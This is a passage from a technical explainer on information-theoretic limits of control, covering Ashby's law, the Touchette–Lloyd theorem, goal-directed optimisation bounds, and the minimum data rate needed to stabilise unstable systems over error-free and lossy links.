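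Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, contrasted these with cause-controlled regulators, which respond to the disturbance itself and avoid some of the limits of error control. Their success depends on the capacity of the channel through which they receive information about the disturbance. If the channel carries at most C bits per disturbance, I(D;R) cannot exceed C, and the outcome's entropy is at least H(D) − C bits. The information also has to arrive in time. Ashby cited nerve fibres that develop myelin sheaths, which speed up their signals, and merchants who cable ahead about a perishable cargo so that the port can prepare for the ship.

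A regulator's channel usually has several links, and *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) considers a chain from a challenge through a sensor and an action to a response. The challenge has two equally likely forms, so a regulator with no information about it succeeds half the time. The information that passes through the whole chain cannot exceed what any single link carries. A 99% success rate requires at least 0.919 bits across every link, so a perfect sensor cannot make up for a weak link between the sensor and the action. According to the preprint, this requirement disappears if the challenge is predictable, the regulator already has the information, or one response works against every challenge.

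In 1970 Conant and Ashby went on to ask what form the best regulator takes.

### Low entropy and bad outcomes

A water bath that stays at 60 °C all day has zero entropy, and so does one that stays at 36.5 °C. Ashby required a good thermostat to keep the temperature within close limits, and those limits had to be the desired ones. Entropy measures only how closely the temperature is held, because its formula uses the probabilities of the outcomes, not the outcomes themselves. Girolami and colleagues make the same objection to measuring control by entropy reduction, and propose judging regulators by a cost function, which assigns a cost to each outcome.

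Entropy can rank two regulators in the wrong order. Suppose one bath spends equal amounts of time at 36.2, 36.4, 36.6 and 36.8 °C, all within the acceptable set. Its temperature has 2 bits of entropy. Another bath stays at 36.5 °C on 99 days out of 100 and boils on the other, ruining whatever is in it, yet its temperature has only 0.081 bits of entropy.

Entropy is also an average over many repetitions. Girolami and colleagues point out that it is the wrong measure for a single attempt, or for a series of attempts that depend on each other, and that the original counting form must then replace it. For an animal, a rare fatal outcome matters more than the average because it ends the series.

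The entropy law can still show that a regulator has too little information to succeed. If g outcomes are acceptable and the regulator always achieves one of them, H(E) is at most log₂ g. It follows that

I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − K − log₂ g.

For the bath with eight disturbances, no buffering and two acceptable temperatures (on target and one degree too warm), the regulator needs at least 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 bits of information about the disturbance. The backward-wired cooler also has 2 bits but never reaches either temperature.

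## How much a controller gains from each bit it observes

Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) that a closed-loop controller can remove at most as much entropy as the best open-loop controller, plus one bit for every bit it observes about the system. Ashby's inequality limits how steady an outcome can be, but it doesn't separate what a controller achieves with its sensor from what it could achieve without one.

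### The theorem and its proof

A system starts in a state X, the controller makes a response R, and the system ends in a state X′. A fixed rule gives the probability of each final state for every pair of starting state and response, so the system can be noisy. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;R).

The left-hand side is the entropy the controller removes. The mutual information I(X;R) is the number of bits the response carries about the starting state. It is zero in open-loop control, because a controller without a sensor cannot adapt its response to the state. ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction any open-loop controller can achieve from any probability distribution over starting states, not just the actual one. Choosing at random among several responses never removes more entropy than the best single response, so one fixed response is enough to reach ΔH_open.

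The 2000 proof relied on the conservation of entropy in a closed system. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gave a more direct one:

1. Consider only the occasions when the controller makes a particular response r. The starting states on those occasions have a distribution of their own, and the controller treats them all alike, as an open-loop controller would. It therefore removes at most ΔH_open, so H(X′|r) ≥ H(X|r) − ΔH_open.
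2. Averaging over the responses gives H(X′|R) ≥ H(X|R) − ΔH_open.
3. Knowing the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|R). Hence H(X′) ≥ H(X|R) − ΔH_open.
4. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|R) is I(X;R).

ΔH_open has to cover every starting distribution because of the first step. A sensor sorts the states into groups, and one fixed response may work much better on one of these groups than on the original mixture.

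### Keeping or flipping a bit

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest system is a single bit, which the controller can only keep or flip. Neither response reduces entropy by itself. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it still is after a flip, so ΔH_open is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller keeps every 0 and flips every 1, so the bit always ends at 0. The controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy.

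If the sensor misreads one bit in a hundred, the final bit is wrong one time in a hundred and retains 0.081 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 0.919 bits, exactly the information the sensor supplied. By this measure, a sensor that is always wrong does as well as a perfect one, because the final bit is then always 1.

A controller can also receive information without reducing the uncertainty of the outcome. Suppose the bit is 1 a tenth of the time and the sensor misreads a tenth of the bits. The sensor supplies 0.211 bits of information, but when it reads 1, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so flipping it does harm as often as good. The final bit is therefore still 1 a tenth of the time.

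The controller would need no information about the bit if it had a third response that set the bit to 0 whatever its value, because the same response would suit both states. This response would remove one bit of entropy from a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so ΔH_open would be 1 and the theorem would be satisfied with I(X;R) = 0. Touchette and Lloyd note that, in the physical world, the controller and its environment must gain at least as much entropy as the system loses.

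*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong that introduces the theorem, compares two ways of blocking noise. Earplugs work without any information about the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the sound and produce its inverse, so they can remove more of it.

### The difference from Ashby's inequality

Rearranged, the theorem becomes

H(X′) ≥ H(X) − I(X;R) − ΔH_open.

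This has the same form as Ashby's inequality with buffering, H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K. But Ashby's D and E are a disturbance and an outcome, which may be different kinds of things, such as a cold flask and a temperature. X and X′ are states of one system at two times, so the difference between their entropies is the reduction in that system's entropy.

The two inequalities also treat the last term differently. Ashby assumed a limit K on how much the system absorbs, whereas Touchette and Lloyd defined ΔH_open from the system's dynamics. Their theorem therefore needs no condition on the outcome table. For a table with definite outcomes, ΔH_open is log₂ k, where k is the largest number of times any outcome occurs in a column. A table without repeats gives zero, as in Ashby's original law. The reset response has two 0s in its column, which gives one bit.

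Unlike buffering, ΔH_open can be negative, which happens when every available response increases the entropy. The controller then needs information just to keep the entropy from growing.

### Holding a chaotic system still

Touchette and Lloyd's example of such a system is the logistic map, in which each value of x between 0 and 1 determines the next:

next x = a·x(1 − x).

With a = 3.7825, the map has a fixed point at about 0.7356. If x is exactly there, it stays there. Otherwise the deviation grows, and x wanders irregularly over much of the range. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke had published a way to stop this wandering in 1990. When x comes close to the fixed point, the controller measures x and adjusts the parameter a slightly, in proportion to the measured deviation.

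The map's Lyapunov exponent measures how fast the map separates nearby values. For this value of *a*, the exponent is 0.59 bits per step, so an interval of possible values becomes about 1.5 times as wide at each step on average. The small adjustments to *a* hardly change this, so ΔH_open is about −0.59 bits. To keep the entropy from growing, the controller needs at least 0.59 bits of new information per step.

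Suppose the sensor can locate x to within 0.001. The controller can choose an adjustment that moves this interval towards the fixed point, but the map still stretches it to about 0.0015, so the controller cannot confine x more tightly than that. The limit is stricter very close to the fixed point, where the map multiplies the size of deviations by a − 2 = 1.78, or 0.83 bits per step. The Lyapunov exponent is lower because it averages over the whole chaotic range.

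Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 controlled trajectories around each of four fixed points. With a sensor that rounded x to a grid, the controller came close to the limit they had calculated from the Lyapunov exponent. With a sensor that added Gaussian noise, it did clearly worse.

A simpler system shows why. Suppose a controller can subtract any amount from a deviation, and that the deviation and the sensor's error are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The sensor's reading, which is their sum, carries half a bit about the deviation. If the controller subtracts the whole reading, it replaces the deviation with the sensor's error, which has the same variance, so it removes no entropy. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance falls to ½, and it removes half a bit of entropy, as much as the reading carries about the deviation.

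### One bit that unlocks hundreds

John Wentworth asked on LessWrong how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) used a rule that works like a lock to answer "arbitrarily many", although the theorem seems to suggest one.

Suppose a display shows 1,000 random binary digits, and its key is a single digit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the controller enters the right key, the display changes to all zeros; otherwise it stays the same. A controller that cannot see the key clears the display half the time, removing 500 bits of entropy on average, while one that sees the key always clears it, removing 1,000 bits. Observing one bit therefore lets the controller remove 500 more bits of entropy, and a longer display would make this gain as large as we like.

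This does not contradict the theorem, because ΔH_open is the maximum over all starting distributions, including one in which the key is always 1. With that distribution, an open-loop controller that always enters 1 would clear the display every time. ΔH_open is therefore 1,000 bits, and the theorem's limit for a controller with one bit of information is 1,001 bits. If ΔH_open were calculated for the actual distribution alone, it would be 500 bits, and the theorem would be false.

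The theorem is therefore least informative about systems with locks in them. In the theorem, the controller's gain from information is only what exceeds the most an open-loop controller could have achieved in the most favorable circumstances.

### Entropy and the probability of success

The one observed bit doubled the controller's chance of clearing the display, from a half to one, which is the largest gain one bit allows. Suppose a sensor can send M different messages. An open-loop controller could pick one at random and respond as if it had received it, and it would guess right one time in M whatever the state. With the same starting distribution, its probability of success is therefore at least 1/M of the closed-loop controller's. A message of one binary digit can thus at most double the best open-loop probability of success, and a message of two can at most quadruple it.

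*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses a guessing game to show that entropy behaves differently. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random and shows the player some of the digits. The player then enters a string, always guessing 1 for the digits they haven't seen. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked.

| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the output | Entropy removed |
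|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Each digit the player sees doubles the chance of a match, but the first removes only 0.09 bits of additional entropy and the last removes 2.83, because entropy depends on the failures as well as the successes. A player who has seen four digits still fails half the time, and the output is then one of many different strings. A player who has seen all five never fails.

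In this game ΔH_open is 1 bit. If the computer picked only 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, a player who always entered 11111 would get 00000 every time. The theorem therefore allows a player who has seen all five digits to remove up to 6 bits. Because the theorem limits only the total reduction, a single digit can still add more than one bit to it.

Optimization power also differs from entropy in that it depends on what the player wants. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines it as the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random selection would produce an outcome at least as good as the actual one. A player who wants 00000 and gets it scores 5 bits, because a random string would be 00000 one time in 32. If the player wanted 10101 instead, the same output would score less, but the entropy would not change.

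### From entropy to cost

An engineer usually wants to minimize a cost, such as the average squared distance from a target. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, proved that the reduction in cost below the best open-loop cost is at most a non-decreasing function of the mutual information, and that this function is zero when the information is zero. Bania defines the function as the largest reduction available with a given amount of information, which limits the result's usefulness because finding the function's values requires solving the control problem first.

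He also derived an explicit one-step limit for squared distance. In his example, the controller can shift a Gaussian deviation by any amount, and the average squared deviation is at least the best open-loop value divided by 4^I, where I is the information in bits. One bit can therefore reduce the average squared deviation to a quarter, which halves the typical deviation. The controller that subtracted half of its noisy reading reaches this limit, since half a bit reduced the variance from 1 to ½.

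Bania bases this limit on a version of the theorem that uses the best open-loop result from the actual starting distribution. The locked display is a counterexample to that version, but the version holds in Bania's example because shifting a deviation never changes its entropy, whatever the starting distribution. Bania also reports that Delvenne and Sandberg suggested in 2013 how to extend the theorem to more general cost functions.

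How much a controller gains from each bit depends on the measure of performance. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, describe a controller that makes jiggling particles drift in one direction by switching a force on and off. The gain in the particles' speed over open-loop control is at most proportional to the square root of the information per measurement, while the gain in power is at most proportional to the information itself. Reducing the information to a quarter therefore halves the limit on the speed gain and reduces the limit on the power gain to a quarter.

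### Repeated control

The theorem covers a single response. If each new state depends only on the current state and response, we can apply it at every step and add up the limits, but the total may be far too high. Suppose a lamp shows the value of an unchanging bit for ten steps and has no effect on it. The sum counts ten bits, although the lamp shows the same bit every time. Cao and Feito point out that only new information reduces the system's entropy further. The right quantity at each step is the mutual information between the state and the response, given all the earlier responses. Touchette and Lloyd proposed a version of their theorem that uses this conditional information.

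Bania calls the multi-step version of the original theorem "very weak". This version compares the controller with the best open-loop strategy over the whole period, and guarantees only that some closed-loop strategy stays within the limit. Other strategies may exceed it, because the sum doesn't include the effect of earlier measurements on later responses.

A controller may also have to act to learn. In another of Bania's examples, a controller has two pushes to move an object from position 1 to position 0, but its lever's direction is unknown, with forwards and backwards equally likely. A first push of 0.5 leaves the object at 1.5 or 0.5. This raises the average squared distance from 1 to 1.25, but the new position shows which way the lever works, so the second push can put the object exactly at 0.

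### Steering towards a goal

Low entropy is not enough to achieve a goal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes Wentworth's result that maximizing any expected utility is equivalent to minimizing a cross-entropy, which is the entropy of the outcomes plus their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution that represents the goal. The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical.

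*Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) measures control by closeness to a goal distribution instead of by entropy reduction. It shows that if a controller always reaches the goal, its information about the state must be at least as large as the smallest average divergence from the goal that any open-loop controller can achieve.

The proof is short when the goal is to succeed every time. Suppose an open-loop controller makes each response as often as the perfect controller does, but without observing the state. In state x it succeeds with probability q, the total frequency of the responses that work there, so its loss in that state is −log₂ q bits. The perfect controller makes only the responses that work, which takes at least −log₂ q bits of information about the state. Averaged over the states, the perfect controller's information is therefore at least the open-loop controller's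 loss. The best open-loop controller loses no more than this one, so the bound holds for it too.

In the post's first example, a person must go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. The person can also stay at home, but that counts as failure. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, the best open-loop strategy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Somebody who always gets it right must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem cannot show that this person has any information, because staying at home also removes all uncertainty about the outcome, by making failure certain.

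The 2026 inequality has an additional correction term for controllers that sometimes fail. The author calls this term irreducible but does not prove that it is. They worked out proofs of the other results with substantial help from language models and published them on LessWrong.

The new measure also applies to goals that require variety. A poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. Reducing the entropy of the player's actions would make the play worse, but reducing their divergence from the best mixture would improve it.

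## The minimum data rate that stabilizes an unstable system

The logistic map pulls nearby values apart, so its controller needed new information at every step to keep the uncertainty from growing. For linear systems, the data-rate theorem gives the exact amount. In the simplest linear system, each step multiplies the deviation from a target by a fixed factor λ. If λ is greater than 1, the system is unstable, because even a tiny deviation grows until something corrects it. If a sensor sends its readings to the controller over an error-free digital link, the controller can keep the deviation bounded when the data rate, the number of bits it receives per step, is more than log₂ λ, but no controller can do so at a lower rate.

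### Tracking an interval of uncertainty

Call the deviation x, the controller's correction u and the disturbance w. Then

next x = λx + u + w,

where w can fall anywhere in a range of width W. The sensor measures x exactly, but at each step it can send only one of 2^R messages, which is R bits. The controller therefore never learns x itself. It knows only an interval that must contain x.

Suppose this interval has length L just before a message. Its length then changes three times:

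1. The sensor divides the interval into 2^R equal parts and sends the number of the part that contains x, which cuts the length to L/2^R.
2. The dynamics multiply the length by λ.
3. The disturbance, whose value the controller does not know, adds W.

The correction moves the centre of the interval back to the target but does not change its length. The result is

next L = λL/2^R + W.

If 2^R is greater than λ, L settles at W/(1 − λ/2^R). Otherwise, L grows forever. R must therefore exceed log₂ λ.

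For λ = 3, the minimum is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits per step. The table gives the length of the interval before each message, in multiples of W, if it starts at W:

| Messages available | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one bit) | 1 | 2.50 | 4.75 | 171 | 9,974 |
| 3 (1.585 bits) | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 (two bits) | 1 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.83 | 3.99 |
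| 8 (three bits) | 1 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

One bit fails because halving the interval does not make up for tripling it. With two bits, the interval's length approaches 4W. At that length, each message cuts the interval to W, the dynamics stretch it to 3W, and the disturbance brings it back to 4W. The deviation from the target is then at most 2W. Three possible messages per step would exactly cancel the stretching, which would be enough without disturbances, but with them the interval grows by W at every step.

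The link can also carry different numbers of bits at different steps, because only the long-run average matters for stability. If the sensor sends two bits on three of every five steps and one bit on the other two, the average is 1.6 bits per step. Each two-bit step multiplies the interval by 0.75, and each one-bit step multiplies it by 1.5. Over five steps the interval is multiplied by about 0.95, so it stays bounded.

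### Why a better code does not help

The minimum stays the same even if the sensor uses a more elaborate code, with unequal parts or with messages that depend on earlier ones. We can show this by counting sequences of messages.

Leave out the disturbances and let the system run for T steps. The controller's corrections depend only on the messages it has received. If two starting positions produce the same series of messages, they get the same corrections, and the distance between them grows by a factor of λ^T. To end up in the same interval of length B, they must have started within B/λ^T of each other. There are 2^(RT) possible series of messages, so the controller can deal with starting positions of total length at most

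2^(RT) × B/λ^T.

If 2^R is less than λ, this total shrinks towards zero as T grows, so it eventually no longer covers all possible starting positions. With λ = 3, one bit per step and a starting interval of length B, the messages can cover at most 1.7% of the starting positions after ten steps.

Equal division can bring the data rate as close to the minimum as we like. It works because the controller uses only the messages the sensor has sent, so the sensor can reproduce all of the controller's information and both can track the same interval. They must start with the same interval, as Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) note about their own scheme in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*.

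When λ is 2 and there are no disturbances, the borderline rate is one bit per step, and each message gives the next binary digit of the starting position. A digit that was too small to matter at first becomes important after enough doublings, and the controller must receive it by then. Minero and colleagues compare this with Shannon's source coding theorem, under which a source that produces H bits of entropy per symbol needs at least H bits per symbol to transmit. An unstable system resembles a source that produces log₂ λ bits per step.

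Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives the same minimum rate. With a fixed correction, a linear system's entropy grows by at least log₂ λ bits per step, so their ΔH_open is at most −log₂ λ. Their theorem does not show, however, that a rate just above the minimum is enough to stabilize the system.

### Several dimensions

Many systems need more than one number to describe their state. If such a system is linear, it has several eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies deviations in different directions. An eigenvalue is unstable if its magnitude is at least one.

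In a system with eigenvalues 3, 1.5 and 0.5, deviations in the third direction halve at every step without control, so the controller can ignore them. The uncertainty in the two unstable directions covers a rectangle. Each step multiplies the rectangle's area by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and a message of R bits divides the area by at most 2^R on average. The rate must therefore exceed log₂ 4.5, or about 2.17 bits per step.

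The general formula is

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum includes only the unstable eigenvalues. It would be a mistake to include the stable one here and calculate with the volume in all three dimensions. The volume grows by a factor of only 3 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, which suggests that 1.17 bits would be enough. At that rate, the region of uncertainty could keep a constant volume while becoming ever longer and thinner.

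To get close to the minimum, the sensor has to distribute its bits according to the eigenvalues. Over five steps, the first direction stretches by 3⁵ = 243, so 8 bits are enough, because they distinguish 256 parts. The second stretches by about 7.6, so 3 bits are enough. The total is 11 bits in five steps, or 2.2 bits per step. Dividing the 11 bits equally would fail, because the first direction would get only 1.1 bits per step.

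The slowest link in the loop determines the effective data rate, as *Information Flow in Event-Based Stabilization of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out, so every link has to meet the minimum. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves that, in a system without disturbances, the sensor's readings must also supply information about the unstable part of the state at least as fast as that part expands. If noise keeps the sensor below this rate, no controller that relies on that sensor can keep the average squared deviation bounded.

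### Bits per second for an inverted pendulum

In continuous time, deviations grow at a rate *a* per second, which control engineers call an unstable pole. Over h seconds the deviation grows by a factor of e^(ah), so the minimum is log₂ e^(ah) bits in h seconds, or

a log₂ e ≈ 1.443a bits per second.

This is also the number of times the deviation doubles in a second, so the controller needs one bit per doubling.

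A pendulum balanced upside down is a standard example. For small angles, its lean grows exponentially at a rate of √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ is the pendulum's length. For a length of one metre, this rate is √9.81 ≈ 3.13 per second, so the lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds and the controller needs at least 4.5 bits per second.

Shorter pendulums fall faster. Baillieul (1999), in *Feedback Designs for Controlling Device Arrays with Communication Channel Bandwidth Constraints*, calculated the minimum data rate for a pendulum one millimetre long. With g rounded to 10 m/s², its growth rate is 100 per second, and the minimum is about 144 bits per second. Even slow modems of the time could easily carry this, but Baillieul was interested in chips with as many as 10,000 tiny actuators sharing a communication link. If each were as unstable as the pendulum, the link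 would have to carry at least 1.44 million bits per second.

*Linear Coding of LTI Sources Over Vector Gaussian Channels* (2026) gives the minimum data rate for a system with several unstable poles as the sum of their real parts, in nats per second. One nat is about 1.443 bits. A complex unstable pole makes the deviation oscillate as it grows, but only its real part counts towards the minimum, because oscillation alone does not spread the possible states apart.

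Baillieul also considered an actuator that can only push left or right with a fixed force. Suppose each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 and the push then moves it 1 unit towards the target. A deviation between −2 and 2 stays in that range forever. For example, 2 becomes 3 − 1 = 2, and 0.1 becomes 0.15 − 1 = −0.85. Doubling the force doubles the range to between −4 and 4. But with a factor of 2.5, no force gives such a range. With a force of 1 unit, a deviation just above 0 becomes roughly −1, then −1.5, then −2.75, and keeps growing in size. Two possible pushes can keep the deviation bounded only if the factor is less than 2.

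The strength of the actuator thus determines how large a deviation it can recover from, and the number of different pushes it can make determines whether it can hold the object at all. The theorem's minimum data rate is not sufficient for a real machine, partly because the theorem assumes that the controller can make corrections of any size. If a pendulum has leaned too far for its motor to right it, it needs a stronger motor, and sending more bits will not help.

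### How the theorem developed

*Fifty Years of Information Based Control Theory*, by Baillieul, Li and colleagues, begins the theorem's history with David Delchamps's papers of 1988 to 1990. Delchamps studied how to stabilize a linear system when the controller receives only rounded measurements. Engineers call the rounding rule a quantizer.

In *Systems with Finite Communication Bandwidth Constraints*, Wong and Brockett (1999) included the communication link in the control problem, with its code and the time each bit takes to arrive. They called a system containable if the controller can keep it within any chosen distance of the target, provided it starts close enough. For a one-dimensional system whose controller has no memory, they found the exact condition for containability. In their model, an observation has to travel to the controller before a command of the same length travels back,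 so each bit of information takes twice as long. With binary digits, their condition is therefore a rate of at least 2a log₂ e, twice the later minimum. The one-metre pendulum would need 9 bits per second. For systems with more dimensions, they acknowledged a large gap between the rate they could prove necessary and the rate they could prove sufficient.

Baillieul gave the condition R > a log₂ e later in the same year. He also stated that no tight bound was known for systems with more than one unstable pole. Girish Nair and Robin Evans published the tightest attainable bounds in 2000. *Control under communication constraints* (Tatikonda, 2000), a doctoral thesis supervised by Sanjoy Mitter at MIT, treated the subject without assuming any particular device. Tatikonda and Mitter published an influential paper under the same title in 2004. Their model had a fixed data rate and bounded disturbances.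 That year, Nair and Evans extended the theorem to unbounded disturbances.

### Disturbances of unlimited size

The interval method depends on knowing the largest possible disturbance. Many models use Gaussian disturbances, which are usually small but have no maximum, so one will eventually push the deviation out of any fixed interval.

In the example with λ = 3 and two bits, the controller expects x to lie within 2W of the target. If x is outside this range, the sensor can only report the outermost part, and the controller makes too small a correction. Once x is more than W/2 outside the range, disturbances of the usual size can no longer bring it back, and it moves further away at each step. A higher data rate postpones this but cannot prevent it. Nair and Evans proved that a quantizer with a fixed number of unchanging parts fails at any data rate if the noise is unbounded.

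Adaptive quantizers solve the problem by changing their scale. When x leaves the current interval, the sensor and the controller "zoom out" to larger and larger intervals, which must grow faster than x, until one contains it. The normal procedure then shrinks the intervals again. Large disturbances can still produce large deviations, so the deviation has no absolute limit. Stability here means that the average of x², or of some other power of |x|, stays bounded.

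Nair and Evans used a quantizer with equal intervals near the centre, wider intervals further out, and one interval at each end that extends to infinity. Their scheme needs only slightly more than log₂ λ bits per step on average, but the number of bits has to vary from step to step.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) considers a link that carries exactly one of M messages at every step. It proves that, for a one-dimensional system that multiplies deviations by *a* at each step, the smallest M that allows stabilization is the first whole number above *a*. A factor of 3 requires four messages, and any factor from 1 up to, but not including, 2 requires two messages, or one bit. The minimum average rate can be much lower. For a factor of 1.5, it is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 bits per step.

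An earlier scheme by Serdar Yüksel needed one more message than this, to warn the controller that x had left the interval. One bit allows only two messages, which leaves none for a warning, so it was unclear whether one bit was enough for factors between 1 and 2.

Kostina and colleagues solved this by giving the same bit different meanings at different times. In most steps, the bit shows whether x is positive or negative. In scheduled steps, it shows whether x is still within the expected limits. The controller has the schedule, so it can interpret the bit without an extra message.

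During a test step, the controller gets no new information about the sign of x and makes no correction, so with a factor of 1.5 the interval grows by half. At each of the next two steps, the sign bit halves the interval before the system stretches it, which multiplies its length by 0.75. Ignoring disturbances, the three steps together multiply the length by 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.84, so the interval still shrinks overall when one step in three is a test. If x fails the test, the controller stops making corrections and the interval expands rapidly until it contains x again.

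### Stability and good performance

A system can be stable in this sense and still perform badly. Baillieul called his minimum a "crude lower bound" for engineering purposes, since it guarantees only that the deviation stays bounded. A controller that also has to respond quickly or tolerate errors in the model needs a much higher rate.

For the one-dimensional system, we can calculate the cost of staying close to the minimum. If r is the number of bits per step above log₂ λ, the shortest interval that any scheme can guarantee before each message is

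L = W/(1 − 2^(−r)).

With λ = 3, the results are as follows:

| Bits per step | Bits above the minimum | Smallest guaranteed L |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.015 | 96W |
| 2 | 0.415 | 4W |
| 3 | 1.415 | 1.6W |
| 4 | 2.415 | 1.23W |
| 8 | 6.415 | 1.01W |

The first few tenths of a bit above the minimum reduce L enormously, but beyond about three extra bits, L shrinks little further. No data rate can make L smaller than W, because the latest disturbance always arrives after the latest message. The pattern of one-bit and two-bit steps described earlier does not quite reach the limit for 1.6 bits. If the steps repeat in the order 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 bits, the interval grows to about 130W before it shrinks again.

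A higher rate also brings the system under control faster. *Feedback control under data rate constraints*, a 2007 review by Nair, Fagnani, Zampieri and Evans, also considers how the time a system takes to reach a target region depends on the rate. Suppose the interval starts 1,000 times too long and there are no disturbances. With λ = 3, two bits per step reduce it to the right length in about 24 steps, and three bits in about 7. At 1.6 bits per step, it takes more than 600 steps.

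The trade-off between data rate and deviation is much less clear in several dimensions. In *Lecture Summary*, Gupta and Murray give a general lower bound on the size of the deviation at each rate, but it is tight only in one dimension. They add that the best-performing coding schemes are largely unknown.

The schemes that come closest to the minimum rate are also complicated. *A Framework for Control System Design Subject to Average Data-Rate Constraints* (Silva, Derpich and Østergaard, 2011) proposed a simpler one, which rounds the signal to a regular grid and gives short binary words to the values that occur most often. It needs at most 1.254 bits per sample more than the minimum, an excess that matters more when the sensor takes samples more often. At ten samples per second, the minimum for the one-metre pendulum is 0.45 bits per sample, and the simple scheme may need 1.71, or 17 bits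 per second instead of 4.5. At two samples per second, it would need at most 7 bits per second.

Designers often accept a similar margin when disturbances are unknown. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) generally requires a higher data rate than the minimum, but notes that a quantizer designed for the particular system can bring the required rate as close to the minimum as desired.

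### Comparison with Ashby's law

The proof that no code can stabilize the system below the minimum rate closely resembles Ashby's counting argument. The starting positions correspond to disturbances, and the series of messages to responses. Ashby's condition that no outcome occurs twice in a column corresponds to the fact that two starting positions more than B/λ^T apart cannot both end up in an interval of length B if they get the same corrections.

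The two results differ in where the required number comes from. Ashby's law gets it by counting the disturbances. According to *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), the law depends heavily on the method of counting, and real-world applications are valid only if that method fits the case.

In the data-rate theorem, the system's dynamics determine the minimum rate. The disturbance w can take infinitely many values, but the minimum for λ = 3 is 1.585 bits per step however finely we distinguish them. An engineer can calculate the minimum for the pendulum from its length and the strength of gravity, without knowing anything about the draughts that might push it over. If the disturbances double in size, the interval doubles in length, but the minimum rate stays the same.

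This is possible because the theorem asks for less than Ashby did. The deviation only has to stay within some limit, which may be very wide, while Ashby's regulator has to keep the outcome in an acceptable set that somebody has chosen in advance. If we fix an acceptable range of width A for the deviation, the size of the disturbances matters again. The interval before each message can be no longer than A, so the number of messages must be at least

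λA/(A − W).

With λ = 3 and A = 4W, the controller needs four messages. If the disturbances double in size, A is only twice their range, and the controller needs six.

The same formula covers buffering. If λ is ½, the system halves its own deviations, and with A = 2W the formula gives one message. A link that always carries the same message conveys no information, so the system stays within the acceptable range without regulation. But if the disturbances at a single step can cover the whole acceptable range, no finite number of messages can guarantee that the system stays within it.

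## Noisy channels, lost messages and nonlinear systems

The minimum of log₂ λ bits per step applies to a link that delivers every bit correctly. Real links, especially wireless ones, lose some messages and corrupt others. Such a link may carry far more than log₂ λ bits per step on average and still fail to stabilize the system, because the deviation keeps growing until correct information reaches the controller.

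### Losing whole messages

Suppose each message tells the controller the exact deviation, but the link loses each message with probability p, independently of the others. When a message arrives, the controller cancels the deviation completely and only the next disturbance remains. If the link then loses k messages in a row, this disturbance grows by a factor of λ^k and its square by λ^(2k). The probability of k losses in a row is p^k, so such runs contribute an amount proportional to (pλ²)^k to the average squared deviation. The sum over all k is finite only if pλ² is less than 1, or

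p < 1/λ².

For λ = 2, the average squared deviation stays bounded only if the link loses fewer than a quarter of the messages. With p = 0.3, a run of ten losses has a probability of only about six in a million, but it multiplies the squared deviation by about a million, so it contributes about 6 to the average. A run of eleven losses is rarer but contributes about 7. Contributions keep increasing with the length of the run, so the average grows without limit, although the deviation is small most of the time.

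Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, use λ = 1.5 and a link that loses half the messages (p = 0.5). Each message is a real number, which can hold any number of bits, so the link's Shannon capacity is infinite. But the average squared deviation grows without limit, because pλ² is 1.125, which is above 1. The average size of the deviation stays bounded, because pλ is 0.75, which is below 1. So whether the link is good enough depends on which average has to stay bounded.

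The same link, which loses half the messages, would be good enough for a bystander who only estimates the system's state. Suppose a different controller with a perfect link has already stabilized the system. If the bystander guesses zero whenever a message is missing, the average squared error is half the average squared deviation, which is finite. Unlike a controller's mistakes, which become part of the next deviation, the bystander's mistakes do not affect the system.

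### Links with a random data rate

Minero and colleagues studied a more general link that carries R bits without error at each step, where R varies at random. Both the sensor and the controller know the current value of R. As in the error-free case, each step multiplies the length L of the interval of uncertainty by λ/2^R, apart from the disturbance, and so multiplies L² by λ²/4^R. If R is independent from step to step, the average of L² stays bounded when

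λ² E[4^(−R)] < 1,

where E denotes the average over the possible values of R.

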